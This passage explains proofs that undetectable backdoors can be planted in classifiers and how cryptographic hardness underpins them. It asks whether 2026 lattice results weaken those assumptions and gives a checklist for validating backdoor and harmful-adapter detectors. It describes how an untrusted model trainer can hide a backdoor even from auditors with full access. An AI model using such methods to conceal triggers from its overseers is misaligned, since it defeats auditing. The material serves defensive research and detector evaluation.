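$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The paper proves three versions of the result:

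| Classifiers covered | What the auditor can examine | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Answers only | Forging a digital signature |
| Those trained with random Fourier features | Weights, training data and the random numbers used in training | Continuous learning with errors, a problem related to lattices |
| Simple networks with one hidden layer of random units | The whole network | Sparse PCA or planted clique, two problems of finding a faint pattern in random data |

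In the first version, activating the backdoor without the key would require forging a digital signature. An auditor could query both the clean classifier and the backdoored one and still not find any input on which they differ. This result does not cover an auditor who can read the weights.

The second version is much stronger. It uses random Fourier features, a simple technique that passes the data through randomly chosen waves and fits a linear classifier to the results. The firm follows the training procedure exactly, on the bank's own data, and cheats only in its choice of random numbers. An auditor who receives everything, including those numbers, still can't tell that the firm cheated.

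The two stronger results don't cover diffusion models or large language models, so they don't prove that the stranger's assistant could hide a backdoor from a company that has its files. The first result is easier to extend, because a website's operator could put the same kind of secret check in ordinary software around any model. A customer who sees only answers could presumably detect it no better than the bank could, but this is an inference from a proof about classifiers.

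These backdoors also differ from most of those described earlier, which researchers planted by adding examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think the latter kind would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, because statistical defences can pick up the added examples. The proofs also concern changes to a classifier's answers. An adapter that draws the neighbour has to contain enough information to reproduce her face, and the proofs don't show whether anyone could hide that equally well.

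The proofs show that no efficient test can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors, however much access the auditor has.

The paper therefore looks at ways to limit the damage from a backdoor without detecting it. A client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the firm ran the training correctly, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't help if the client also relies on the firm's expertise. Training the model a little further may not work, since the researchers show that backdoors based on signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the client knows roughly how much the attacker alters the inputs.

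### Whether the proofs' assumptions still hold

Each guarantee would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the hard problem it depends on. Lattice problems involve finding particular points in a regular grid with very many dimensions, and their assumed difficulty was challenged twice in 2026.

In August, a proposed quantum algorithm appeared to solve several lattice problems efficiently. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three other researchers soon proved that the algorithm could not work, even if its argument were repaired.

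Anthropic's result of 30 November is sound but narrower. The company's unreleased models found a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which have extra regularity and underlie several new encryption standards. Cryptographers reviewed the work. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. It would still need an absurd number of operations to break the standards in use. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers behind the backdoor proofs, says in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the result matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

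The proof for random Fourier features relies on lattices in general, without the extra structure, and Anthropic found no better attack on these general lattices. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says that the other three papers released that day raise its confidence in them. The proof's assumption therefore appears to stand, although the evidence is indirect because the reviewers were assessing encryption, not backdoors in classifiers.

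IT-Administrator also mentions somewhat faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The refutation does not by itself undermine the proof for simple networks, which assumes that planted clique has no polynomial-time solution. An algorithm for the logic problem that is merely faster than exponential does not provide one.

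The first version of the result is the safest, because it holds as long as one secure signature scheme exists. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a new standard, but an attacker could use a different scheme.

### A validation checklist

An auditor can check whether a detector works on the models it is meant for, but can't test for every possible backdoor. The same check applies to any method that gives a model a score.

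1. Hold out whole sources. Keep back everything from at least one dataset, one maker and one training program, and test the detector on those models alone. A random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, which makes the detector look better than it is.

2. Shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again, several times. The average AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays higher, information from the test set is leaking into training. Passing this check does not rule out a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any accidental feature that goes with them.

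3. Train a separate classifier on the recipe alone, meaning the rank, learning rate, number of training pictures and size of the weight changes. In the Civitai sample of Suriyakumar and colleagues, the median adult adapter had 590 training pictures and the median ordinary one 360, so even that number carried some information. If the recipe predicts the label nearly as well as the detector does, test the detector again on harmful and harmless models with matching recipes.

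4. Include hard negatives, which are harmless models that closely resemble the target. For a detector of children's faces, these are adapters trained on adult faces. For the neighbour, they are adapters of her sister, and for a search for hidden behaviour, models with harmless quirks. Report the false positive rate on them separately, since thousands of easy landscapes would otherwise hide it.

5. Fix the threshold before the final test. Suppose an auditor sets it at the highest score among 100 harmless adapters. The detector then flags none of those 100, but a new harmless adapter of the same kind has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher, which means nearly 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 uploads. Bringing the expected rate down to 1 in 1,000 takes 999 harmless adapters.

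6. Have a person review every flag before the platform acts on it, using the description and training record where the law forbids generating images. Mix in some uploads that passed, without marking them, so that the reviewer doesn't simply defer to the detector. The verdicts show what share of flags are right, but they are a poor guide to what the detector missed. If it missed 15 of the 100 harmful uploads, reviewers would have to check about 18,000 of those that passed to have a 95% chance of finding even one.
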